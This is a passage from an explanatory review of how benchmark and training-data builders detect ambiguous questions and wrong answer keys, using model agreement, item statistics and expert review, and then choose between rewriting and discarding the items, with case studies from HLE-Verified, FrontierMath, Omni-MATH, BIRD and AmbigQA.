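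The judge in the last step can fail too. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied models that act as judges during training and found that they reject correct answers across whole categories of questions. For questions of the form "In what country is X?", the judges rejected 62% of the correct answers that a Llama model was confident in. A filter with such a judge would reject valid alternatives across the whole category, and extra sampling would not fix that.

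Reflection AI more thoroughly checks questions it takes from online science forums. A model solves each question several times, a judge grades the attempts, and a model then reviews the question, the reference answer and the graded attempts together. If several attempts agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference is probably wrong. If a rejected attempt is defensible under another reading of the question, the question is ambiguous. If equivalent answers received different grades, the grading is wrong. Any remaining failures are attributed to the question's difficulty.

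Mistakes do less harm in training data than in a benchmark. Reflection AI started with over a million maths and science questions, so it could tolerate losing sound ones to false alarms. Such losses would matter more in a benchmark of a few hundred questions, so its builder would want a person to confirm that each flagged question is flawed.

### Suspicious patterns across many models

Auditors can also look for faulty questions without reading any responses, by comparing which models got each question right. Models with high overall scores should answer a sound question correctly more often than models with low scores. If the weaker models do better, the stronger ones may be giving a correct answer that is missing from the answer key. For this reason, Reflection AI filters out questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one.

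Truong and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They calculate several statistics for each item from many models' responses, and flag the item if any value falls outside the range expected for a valid item. Experts then review the flagged items, with a language model making a first pass to save time. Across nine benchmarks, *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that up to 84% of the flagged items were faulty. The statistics can't distinguish an ambiguous question from a wrong answer key or a grading error, so the reviewer has to identify the fault.

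Another warning sign is when models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in a preprint dated December 1, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key.

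The answer key was wrong in 63 of the 69 cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. In one of the remaining two, the experts preferred a different choice, and in the other, no choice was fully correct. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of these 63 errors, so 29 were new.

According to one of the wrong answer keys, US net exports and GDP both fall when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

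EconoTimes gives no count of ambiguous questions among the 69. The six unresolved cases, 9% of the total, are the most likely candidates. The 63 wrong answer keys should not count as evidence about ambiguity.

A sample of questions on which all 12 models agree on an answer other than the key should contain few ambiguous questions. If two choices are equally good and each model picks one at random, the chance that all 12 pick the one missing from the key is 1 in 4,096. Even if each model picks that choice 90% of the time, all 12 agree on it only 28% of the time. Looking for unanimous answers is therefore a good way to find wrong keys but a poor way to find ties. It also excludes every question on which models disagree, and Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that leading models disagreed with one another on 16% to 38% of the items in two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

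A search that relied on unanimity would also have missed 60% of the known wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them.

Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated experts. In *Shared Imagination* (2025), one model invented questions about things that don't exist, and other models answered them. Their answers matched the one the first model had marked as correct surprisingly often, especially when both models came from the same family. Twelve models from three companies may therefore share a mistake. The 61 correct answers out of 63 suggest that such mistakes were rare in MMLU, but they may be more common in subjects that models know less well.

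*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looks for faults by disturbing a model with random noise and watching how its preference among the choices changes. One question it flags is what a self-referential book by Kramer might be about. The answer marked correct is "coffee table", and the other choices are a counter, a backpack and a bedside table. The paper calls this question underspecified, but anyone who has seen the right episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* knows the answer. Naming the show would make the question fairer, but it has only one right answer either way. An automatic method can easily flag a question as faulty only because the model doesn't know the answer.

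### Models flag and people confirm

In the most informative audit of ambiguity, *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) combined models with human reviewers. They took items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, where each item has a document, a statement and a label showing whether the document supports the statement. They first used a language model to drop statements that were unclear on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." That step removed about 42% of the items, and further filtering and balancing left 1,749.

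Four models then judged each statement and explained their reasoning. In about 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three more model judges checked the reasoning in those items for completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness. If all three approved the reasoning, the item went to human reviewers. This left 344 items, a fifth of the set, for people to review, which took about four minutes per item.

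Two of the paper's authors reviewed each of the 344 items, judging whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. An item counted as mislabeled if both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, and as a model error if both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable. All other items counted as ambiguous.

At first the two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the items. Seo and colleagues therefore reviewed 171 of them again. In 106, the reviewers had disagreed about the reasoning although neither considered the item debatable, which suggested that one of them had made an error. In the other 65, they agreed about the reasoning but not about whether the item was debatable.

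After this second round, 159 items were ambiguous, 117 had wrong labels and 68 were model errors. Yue and Vance's unanimous disputes would suggest more wrong labels than ambiguous items. Much of the difference probably comes from the search method, because Seo and colleagues needed only one of four models to dissent.

They put the 159 ambiguous items in a separate dataset called GrayFacts. The other 1,590, with the wrong labels corrected, became ClearFacts. They also sorted GrayFacts by the main source of ambiguity:

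| Type | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document gives part of a person's name and the statement gives all of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A phrase has several meanings, or the claim is vague |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader must know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

The low initial agreement is a reason for caution about treating all 159 items as ambiguous. Some are ambiguous in the sense used here, but others may only be difficult, and a reviewer with more time or expertise could perhaps settle them. The knowledge category seems especially doubtful, because whether H₂O is water doesn't depend on how anyone reads the statement, although it may be unclear whether the task allows outside knowledge.

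OpenAI's o1 scored only 9.4 out of 100 on GrayFacts against the original labels, far below what random guessing would achieve on a two-way choice. Seo and colleagues suspect that the source benchmarks treat unclear cases differently. A simpler explanation for at least part of the low score is that an item could enter GrayFacts only if a model had disagreed with its label and given convincing reasons. o1 was not one of the four models that flagged items, but it evidently disagreed with the labels on mostly the same items. This search method therefore finds ambiguous items on which models tend to oppose the label, and these may not resemble ambiguous items in general.

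### Lucky matches

Nobody reviewed the other 1,405 items in Seo and colleagues' set. All four models agreed with the label on many of them, but some of these items may still be ambiguous. If an ambiguous item's label happens to match the reading that most models prefer, the models all appear to be right. If four models each independently choose the label's reading 80% of the time, all four will choose it in 41% of cases. Seo and colleagues therefore describe their figure of 9.1% ambiguous items as a minimum.

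The same problem affects any search that starts from failed responses. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured it on VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures for which ten people answered each question. It counts an answer as disputed if few of the ten gave it. With a limit of three out of ten, 53% of the questions that every model failed had a disputed answer, compared with 13% of all questions. Searching the failed questions is therefore efficient, but if they made up, say, 5% of the benchmark, the search would find only about a fifth of the disputed answers. Some disputes are only differences in wording, so these figures overstate ambiguity.

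An auditor can estimate how much such a search misses by also checking a random sample of the questions that models got right. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, did this with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. Claude reviewed 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models in the study missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 solved. The researchers shuffled the questions and hid the models' answers, so the auditor couldn't tell which group a question came from.

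The auditor answered each question itself before rating the key. It could rate the key as correct, as wrong or outdated, as correct but with an equally defensible alternative, or as belonging to an ambiguous or flawed question. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then examined all 136 complaints, and 125 survived. These categories let builders count ambiguity separately from wrong keys. However, the audit used no human experts, and its reviewers may share blind spots with the models that took the test.

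A sample of 60 is enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If an auditor found no faults in 60 randomly chosen questions, the true rate among solved questions could still be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 questions with no faults.

The auditor has to confirm that the answer key is correct and also look for other correct answers, as AmbigQA's workers did. Looking for other answers takes much more work per question, but a builder could do it for a random sample and use the result to estimate how many ambiguous questions the quicker methods missed.

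## How do builders choose between rewriting and discarding?

Once an auditor confirms that a question has more than one answer, the builder has to decide whether to rewrite or discard it. An ambiguous question is harder to repair than a wrong answer key, which the builder can usually correct without changing the question, because somebody has to decide what the ambiguous question should have asked.

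### Four tests

Builders' protocols differ in detail, but between them they apply four tests:

1. Can anyone recover the reading that the writer intended?
2. Can the question state that reading without testing something else?
3. Can an expert verify the answer to the new version?
4. Is the repair worth its cost?

The gold answer often shows which reading the question's writer intended. If the gold answer to the *Jungle Book* question is Scarlett Johansson, the writer meant the 2016 film. When the gold answer doesn't settle it, a worked solution or the original source may. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) repaired Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems. When a problem lacked information, they looked for it online or with GPT-5.1, and tagged the problem if they couldn't find it.

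Adding "2016" to the *Jungle Book* question removes the ambiguity without changing the fact being tested. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for classical Islamic scholarship, where recognised scholars may give different valid answers to the same question. Where necessary, its questions name the source, author or school whose position alone counts as correct.

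Other repairs change the task. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when *x* = 3, but has no figure. The reference solution gives the sides as *x*, *x* + 1, 6 and 10. A builder could add these lengths to the question, but the question would no longer test whether a model can read a diagram.

How easily builders can verify a rewritten question depends on the subject. In mathematics, two experts can solve the new version separately and compare their answers. In a field where experts follow different conventions, the new answer may be as debatable as the old one.

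Rewording a question takes more than an expert's time, because every model then has to answer the new version. If a builder discards the question instead, they can recompute the scores from the responses the models have already given. But writing a replacement of the same quality may take more work than either rewording or discarding.

### The high jump question

Suppose a benchmark asks "Who won the men's high jump at the Tokyo Olympics?" and the answer key is "Barshim". The intended reading is easy to recover. The writer wanted the gold medallist and probably didn't know there were two.

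A question with tied answers is harder to rewrite than an ambiguous one, because it is clear but has more than one correct answer. The builder can ask for all the tied answers, as in "Name every athlete who won gold in the men's high jump at the Tokyo 2020 Olympics." The answer key becomes "Barshim and Tamberi", and the scoring rule has to require both names. The new question is somewhat harder to answer, since a model that knows only one winner now fails.

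An expert can verify the new answer in minutes from the World Athletics report on the final, so the repair takes little work and the question passes all four tests. A builder might still discard it if the scoring program accepts only one name, or if a question about an event with a single winner would work just as well.

### Sorting the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. After several outside reviews had reported errors in it, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole benchmark and sorted it into three parts:

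| Part | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

They judged each item's question, final answer and rationale (the reference solution) separately. A question is valid if it is consistent and gives enough information for a unique or properly qualified solution. It may leave out assumptions that are standard in its field, so a physics question doesn't have to state a convention that every physicist uses, even if a lay reader would see two possible meanings.

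In the first stage, outside experts judged whether the three parts of each item were valid. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and Zhai and colleagues compared the models' answers with the key. The team's own experts then made the final decision. If strong models consistently failed a question, the experts might recheck it for a missing condition or a wrong key, but they didn't treat agreement among models as proof that a key was right. An item passed only if the experts had positive evidence that both its question and its answer were sound.

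The second stage dealt with faulty items that seemed repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, first to the question, then to the solution and final answer. If a repair would substantially change what the item was meant to test, the teams marked it as beyond repair. Models generated further corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined the proposals, keeping edits as small as possible. Finally, a model audited each repaired item, with instructions to reject any uncertain cases.

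Zhai and colleagues attempted these repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check an answer independently. The team put an item in the uncertain set if settling it would have required a non-standard assumption, an authoritative outside source or expertise they lacked, or if the experts still disagreed. They published these 689 items, each labelled with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed, so specialists can still repair them.

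This procedure probably excludes some sound items. Zhai and colleagues accept this because they think a flawed item distorts scores, while losing a sound one mainly reduces coverage. A short calculation partly supports their view. Suppose a benchmark has *N* items, a model's average score on all but one of them is *a*, and the model would answer a sound version of the remaining item correctly with probability *p*. If the remaining item is flawed and the model always loses the point, keeping it makes the expected score *p*/*N* too low. If the item is sound, dropping it changes the expected score by (*a* − *p*)/*N*, which is zero for an item of average difficulty.

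With 500 items and *a* = *p* = 0.8, keeping the flawed item lowers the model's score by 0.16 percentage points, and dropping the sound one doesn't change it on average. The argument is weaker when the dropped items are unusually hard, because *a* is then larger than *p* and dropping them raises the score.

It can also be difficult to say what an item was meant to test. One HLE question is about speculative decoding, a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, or token. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips use different routines for the two jobs and these produce slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1. In theory, the method accepts a token *t* with probability

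min(1, *P*<sub>target</sub>(*t*) / *P*<sub>draft</sub>(*t*)),

which is 1 when both models assign the token the same probability.

They classify the old key as incorrect. But the question arguably has two readings, one about the algorithm in theory and one about how it runs on real hardware. The original rationale shows that the writer meant the second. Adding "on a real graphics chip" to the question might have preserved the writer's purpose better than changing the key.

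### How much of the trouble was ambiguity

Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 categories: five for questions, ten for rationales and four for answers. Three of these concern ambiguity most directly:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Semantic error (question) | The question is ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified |
| Missing information (question) | The question omits something needed to solve it or to make the solution unique |
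| Ambiguous or ill-defined answer | The key is too vague to check or isn't in the form that the question requires |

An answer key that lists only one of several tied answers would probably fall under a different category, "incomplete answer". No category covers only ambiguity, since "semantic error" also includes contradictions and "missing information" includes questions that nobody could solve.

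Among the revised items, incorrect answer keys made up 71% of the answer faults in chemistry, 78% in computer science, 80% in physics, 89% in mathematics and 97% in biology and medicine. The most common question fault in mathematics, chemistry and computer science was notation or formatting that distorted the meaning, which accounted for 95% of question faults in computer science. Semantic errors, which include ambiguity, were the most common question fault only in physics, where they made up 57% of a small number of faults.

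Ambiguity probably plays a larger part in the uncertain set. Zhai and colleagues trace the "uncertain" labels mainly to unclear assumptions, ambiguous notation, incomplete derivations and unstated conventions. The labels cluster in certain subjects. Among the items that didn't pass unchanged, more than 92% of questions were valid in mathematics and in biology and medicine, compared with 30% in physics and between 22% and 27% in engineering, in the humanities and social sciences, and in the "other" category. Most of the remaining questions in these subjects were uncertain rather than definitely faulty.

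Part of this pattern comes from the protocol. Zhai and colleagues didn't attempt repairs in engineering or the humanities, so a doubtful question in those subjects could only go into the uncertain set. That doesn't explain the result for physics, which was one of the five fields where they did repair questions.

### Scores on HLE after the repairs

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and revised versions of the items without pictures, averaging five runs per model. They scored the full set and, separately, the items whose question or answer they had changed. The table gives the percentage of correct responses:

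| Model | Full set, original | Full set, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
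| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Scores rose by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points on the full set and 30 to 40 on the changed items. The models stayed in the same order on the full set, except that the revision broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On the changed items, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

If models score about the same on the unchanged items both times, dividing the gain on the full set by the gain on the changed items should give the changed items' share of the set. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95 divided by 38.04, or 26%, and for the other models it is between 24% and 29%. So only about a quarter of the items in this test seem to have a new question or answer, although Zhai and colleagues count 46% of HLE as revised. Many of the other revised items presumably have only a corrected rationale, which doesn't affect scores.

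The gain of 30 to 40 points doesn't measure the effect of making an average question clearer, because wrong keys were the main fault in the answers, and models score low on items with wrong keys until the keys are corrected. Models also helped find the faults and suggested corrections, so the new keys may match models' answers somewhat more often than keys from experts alone would.

Zhai and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures for ambiguous questions. The closest evidence is the models' average stated confidence, which rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after the repair on items with a faulty question but hardly changed on the full set. This suggests that the repaired questions were clearer to the models, though the repairs also included corrections to notation and facts.

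### A voting rule that favours repair

BioEVAL is a bioengineering benchmark with 380 multiple-choice questions from 22 research groups. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on it and then audited the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly (three at most) and 20 that every model had answered correctly.

Ye and colleagues shuffled the 40 questions and didn't tell the reviewers how the models had done. Experts from 17 of the groups voted to retain, revise or remove each question in their own field. They cast 231 votes, with a median of five per question. The following rules turned the votes into decisions:

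- The panel had a consensus if at least three experts voted and at least two-thirds of them agreed on whether the question needed a change.
- If the consensus was for a change, Ye and colleagues removed the question only when removal votes outweighed revision votes. A vote for "revise or remove" counted half for each.
- If the panel was split, the question went back for revision.
- If fewer than three experts voted and none objected, the question stayed.

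These rules favour revision. Suppose three of five experts vote to retain a question and two vote to remove it. Only 60% agree, so the panel is split and the question goes back for revision, although nobody voted for that. A tie between revision and removal also leads to revision.

| Group | Retained | To revise | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hardest questions | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 questions that all models answered correctly | 15 | 5 | 0 |
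| Total | 19 | 19 | 2 |

The reviewers blamed many of the models' failures on ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or a second defensible answer. Ye and colleagues don't count these reasons separately, but the reviewers' comments make this audit better evidence about ambiguity than most. Five questions needed revision even though all 21 models had matched the key, so some of these questions may be ambiguous ones that the models matched by luck.

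Nobody had rewritten the 19 questions when Ye and colleagues reported their results. They withheld all 21 flagged questions and recalculated the scores on the other 359 without rerunning the models. Deciding to revise a question therefore had the same effect on the published scores as deciding to remove it.

Leaving out the 21 questions could have raised the score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by almost four points. It scored 90% on the remaining 359 questions, or about 323 correct answers, and had also answered the five withheld easy questions correctly. If it missed all 16 of the withheld hard ones, its score on the original 380 questions was 328/380, or 86%. The audit covered only the easiest and hardest questions, so the other 340 probably include more that need revision.

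### Repairs in two mathematics benchmarks

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, mostly unpublished problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) and reported that mathematicians had checked each problem for mistakes and ambiguity. When reviewers checked a random sample a second time, they found errors in about one problem in 20.

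The true rate was far higher. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the benchmark, and Epoch AI released a second version on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these totals:

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
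| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Of the original 350 problems, 147 (42%) were faulty. Epoch AI removed 4% of the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 but 37% of those in Tier 4. The hardest problems are presumably also the hardest to repair and verify, though Tier 4 had only 19 faulty problems.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and notes that scores rose for all models while rankings stayed similar. It doesn't separate ambiguous problems from wrong answer keys, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from clearer wording.

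Ballon and colleagues sorted Omni-MATH by a different standard. A mathematician checked all 4,428 problems twice to see whether each one displayed properly, gave enough information to be solved, and had a result that a judge model could compare with a reference answer. The revised benchmark, Omni-MATH-2, has 647 edited problems and 247 tagged ones. The tagged problems remain in the full dataset, but Ballon and colleagues left them out of the 4,181-problem version for scoring exact answers.

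| Tag | Problems |
|---|---|
| Asks for a proof | 115 |
| Depends on an image | 61 |
| Asks for an estimate | 54 |
| Should delete | 25 |

A problem can have more than one tag, so the numbers add up to more than 247. Most of these problems aren't ambiguous. For example, a request for a proof can be clear, but a judge that only compares final answers can't score it properly. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's scoring rule, but the judge marked it wrong because it didn't equal the exact value.

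The "should delete" group includes empty problems, duplicates and problems that contain their own solution. It also includes a question about the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a 2023 mathematics tournament. The intended reading is clear, but nobody can work out the answer without the question papers.

Many of the 647 edits are formatting changes, such as removing illegal characters. Ballon and colleagues also count tagging as an edit, so the 647 and 247 may overlap. Neither number shows how many ambiguous problems they clarified.

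Reading each problem twice didn't catch every ambiguity. Ballon and colleagues later examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which two judge models disagreed, and found 14 faults in the benchmark. Three were badly posed problems whose ambiguity showed only when someone tried to solve them. The other 11 were wrong or incomplete reference answers, which the original review hadn't covered.

One of those 11 problems asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition, *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1), which Ballon and colleagues confirmed as the complete answer. The question is sound, so the remedy is to replace the answer key.

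### Whether builders prefer repair

In each of these projects, builders repaired more items than they removed or set aside. So did the builders of the benchmark on Islamic scholarship, where experts reviewed the 462 of 3,465 items that automatic checks had flagged.

| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Repaired or marked for repair | Removed or set aside | What the repairs include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
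| HLE-Verified | 2,500 | 1,143 | 689 | Questions, answers and rationales |
| BioEVAL | 40 | 19 | 2 | Revisions still to come |
| FrontierMath v2 | 350 | 135 | 12 | Errors of unstated kinds |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 4,428 | 647 | 247 | Formatting, missing information and tags |
| Islamic scholarship | 462 | 112 | 0 | Questions, answers, choices and scoring rules |

These proportions show that builders often think a faulty item is worth saving. They are much weaker evidence of how builders treat ambiguous questions, because they count every corrected answer key as a repair. A builder who knows the right answer has little reason to discard a sound question. If most faults are wrong keys, as they seem to be in HLE's answers, repairs will outnumber removals even if the builder discards every ambiguous question.

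The HLE results suggest that builders set ambiguous questions aside more often than other faulty items. Zhai and colleagues list unclear assumptions and ambiguous notation among the main reasons for uncertainty, while most of the answer faults they repaired were incorrect answers. They therefore probably repaired a smaller share of the ambiguous questions than the overall figures imply, but they don't report that share.

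The best evidence of builders rewording unclear questions comes from Gaben and colleagues. Of the 112 items they corrected, they reworded 82 because the question was ambiguous, had an unclear scope or relied on hidden context. They deleted none. However, they had a reason to avoid deletion whatever a question's quality, because they wanted to keep the benchmark balanced across seven disciplines, each with 491 to 497 items.

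The choice also depends on how hard a question is to replace. An expert has to invent each FrontierMath problem and others have to check it, so correcting a small error saves a lot of work. Reflection AI could drop doubtful questions more freely because it had plenty of others, and SimpleQA's builders could do so because they could write new ones fairly easily.

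## What can go wrong when a question is rewritten?

Rewriting a question can introduce faults that the original didn't have. The new question may also test something slightly different, even if the builder keeps edits as small as possible, as the HLE-Verified team tried to do. An item from the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD shows how much a careful repair can change.

### The slowest third lap

Example 985 in BIRD's development set asks which driver in the French Grand Prix "has the slowest time in the 3rd lap". *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question omits two conditions. The database contains several races called the French Grand Prix, and the question doesn't specify one or ask for all of them combined. It also doesn't specify whether to return the driver's name or ID number.

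The reference query settles both points. It searches every French Grand Prix and returns an ID, so Jin and colleagues rewrote the question to match:

| | Original question | Corrected question |
|---|---|---|
| Races | "the French Grand Prix" | The race in any year "throughout its history" |
| Output | "who" | "Please specify the driver id" |
| Length | 19 words | 38 words |

The reference query also had a fault that has nothing to do with ambiguity. The database stores lap times as text, and the query sorted them as text. A text sort compares one character at a time, so it treats "11:00" as smaller than "2:00" because 1 comes before 2. The corrected query converts each time to milliseconds before sorting. With shorter table names, it looks like this:

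```sql
SELECT l.driverId
FROM lapTimes l JOIN races r ON l.raceId = r.raceId
WHERE r.name = 'French Grand Prix' AND l.lap = 3
ORDER BY CAST(substr(l.time, 1, instr(l.time, ':') - 1) AS INTEGER) * 60000
       + CAST(substr(l.time, instr(l.time, ':') + 1) AS REAL) * 1000 DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

BIRD's data didn't expose the sorting mistake, so a model could make the same mistake and still earn the point. Jin and colleagues therefore added a driver named "test test", with the ID 1111 and a third lap of 11:00.365. The corrected query returns this driver, but a text sort doesn't.

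The rewritten question is easier to interpret because it specifies which races and which column to use. But the extra row makes the query harder to write and makes BIRD's hint for this item misleading. The hint defines the slowest time as the maximum of the time column, but that column stores text, and with the extra row its maximum is the wrong lap. Jin and colleagues describe changes to the question, the query and the data for this item, but not to the hint. A model can still find the right lap by using another column in the same table, which gives the times in milliseconds.

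The new version is also less natural, because few people who follow racing want a driver's ID number and the correct answer is now a driver who never existed. The question didn't need to double in length. "Across all French Grands Prix, which driver ID has the slowest third lap?" supplies both missing conditions in 13 words.

Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of the 100 BIRD items they sampled. They reworded the question in 19 of them and changed the data in six.

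### Four risks

The words a benchmark builder adds to clarify a question can give away the answer. AmbigQA's workers split "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" into a botanical question and a culinary one. Each has a single answer, but a model could guess it from the added word alone, because many foods are fruits in botany but vegetables in cooking.

A rewritten question can contain its own answer and still meet a formal definition of a good rewrite. Tang and colleagues require a clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be correct for the original question, and they treat two clarifications with the same answer as equivalent. Because a question that contains its answer could meet these conditions, they also tell the model writing the clarifications not to include the answer unless the original question already does.

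A rewrite can also test different knowledge or a different skill. Under the same definition, "Who played Black Widow in *The Avengers*?" is a valid clarification of the *Jungle Book* question, because the answer is Scarlett Johansson. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but say it causes no trouble in practice, because their method generates each clarification from both the original question and the answer.

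Rewriting can also change a question's subject in smaller ways that are easy to miss. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) describes a pilot by Firoozi and colleagues in which GPT-4o revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions free of writing flaws, but only 14 of the 20 kept their intended content, so at least three of the 17 well-written questions had changed in content.

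Another ambiguity may survive the rewrite. The corrected BIRD question asks for the slowest third lap "in any of these races". Most readers will look for one driver overall, but some could reasonably list the slowest driver in each race. A builder who has just fixed two ambiguities may not notice a third, so it is worth giving the new version to somebody who hasn't seen the old one.

Rewriting can also introduce new mistakes. Jin and colleagues' corrected query, as printed in the paper, would fail in SQLite because it refers to a table by its full name after giving it a shorter alias. The mistake may be only in the figure, but a similar one in a benchmark's files would leave the item with no valid answer key.

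### Faults in AmbigQA's human rewrites

Tang and colleagues checked some of the AmbigQA workers' rewrites by hand while building AmbigQA-HQ, a cleaner set of 100 questions. They took 96 from AmbigQA and wrote the other four themselves. Their examples show four kinds of error in the rewrites and answers:

| Fault | Question | AmbigQA's version | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewrite still has several answers | Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | One rewrite for the salesgirl and one for the "Eliminator girls", who are three women | Four rewrites, one for each woman |
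| A rewrite adds a reading that the question doesn't support | When did *The Haves and the Have Nots* start? | The stage play, the TV series and episodes 105–107 | Only the play and the series |
| Several rewrites have the same answer | Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Six rewrites with two different answers | Two rewrites |
| The answer is wrong | When was the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* film made? | Filmed in July 1974 | Filmed in July and August 1973 |

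They also found that the workers had missed some plausible readings altogether.

Other questions originally had only one answer, and the workers created more by changing what the question asked. For "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?", they wrote one version about the first person and another about the first woman, though the original question isn't limited to women. They also split a question about when and where the Winter Olympics began into a "when" question and a "where" question, although its writer clearly wanted both. Tang and colleagues left such questions out.

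One of these exclusions is debatable. They say that "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" has one answer, and that the workers changed its scope by adding years such as 2016 and 2017. This is right for somebody who asks the question today, but a benchmark may store the same answer for years, and that answer will be wrong after the next release. A benchmark builder would still need to add a date or discard the question.

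AmbigQA-HQ shows what kinds of errors occur in human rewrites, but not how common they are. Tang and colleagues were selecting good questions, and they give no error rate for AmbigQA as a whole. The errors probably affect scores. When GPT-5.5 listed every plausible answer to each question, its average F1 was 46.9 on 1,000 AmbigQA questions and 68.5 on AmbigQA-HQ. Tang and colleagues think annotation errors are the likely reason for the gap, but they also chose the AmbigQA-HQ questions by hand, which may have made that set easier.

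### When language models do the rewriting

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could repair multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Model judges first identified which of 19 writing rules from education research each question broke. The rules require, for example, a clear question, one right answer and plausible wrong choices. Three other models then used the list of flaws to rewrite each question, and the judges checked the result.

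| Rewriting model | Two or more flaws, before | Two or more flaws, after | No flaws, after | At least one new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

All three models removed flaws, but most of the rewritten items had a new flaw. For Claude Sonnet, the last two columns add up to 100%, so nearly every item that it didn't fully repair also gained a new flaw.

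These figures probably overstate the damage, because the judges check every item against 19 rules and false alarms add up. If they wrongly reported a violation 5% of the time, independently for each rule, they would find at least one flaw in 62% of perfectly written items (1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>). Moore and Diana also caution that no expert confirmed the results, although Moore is a co-author of *BenchMarker*.

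The new flaws aren't all ambiguities, because some of the rules concern grammar or the order of numerical choices. Balepur and colleagues don't report how many rewrites made a question less clear or gave it a second right answer. The models also had only one attempt at each item, though Balepur and colleagues recommend checking and revising repeatedly.

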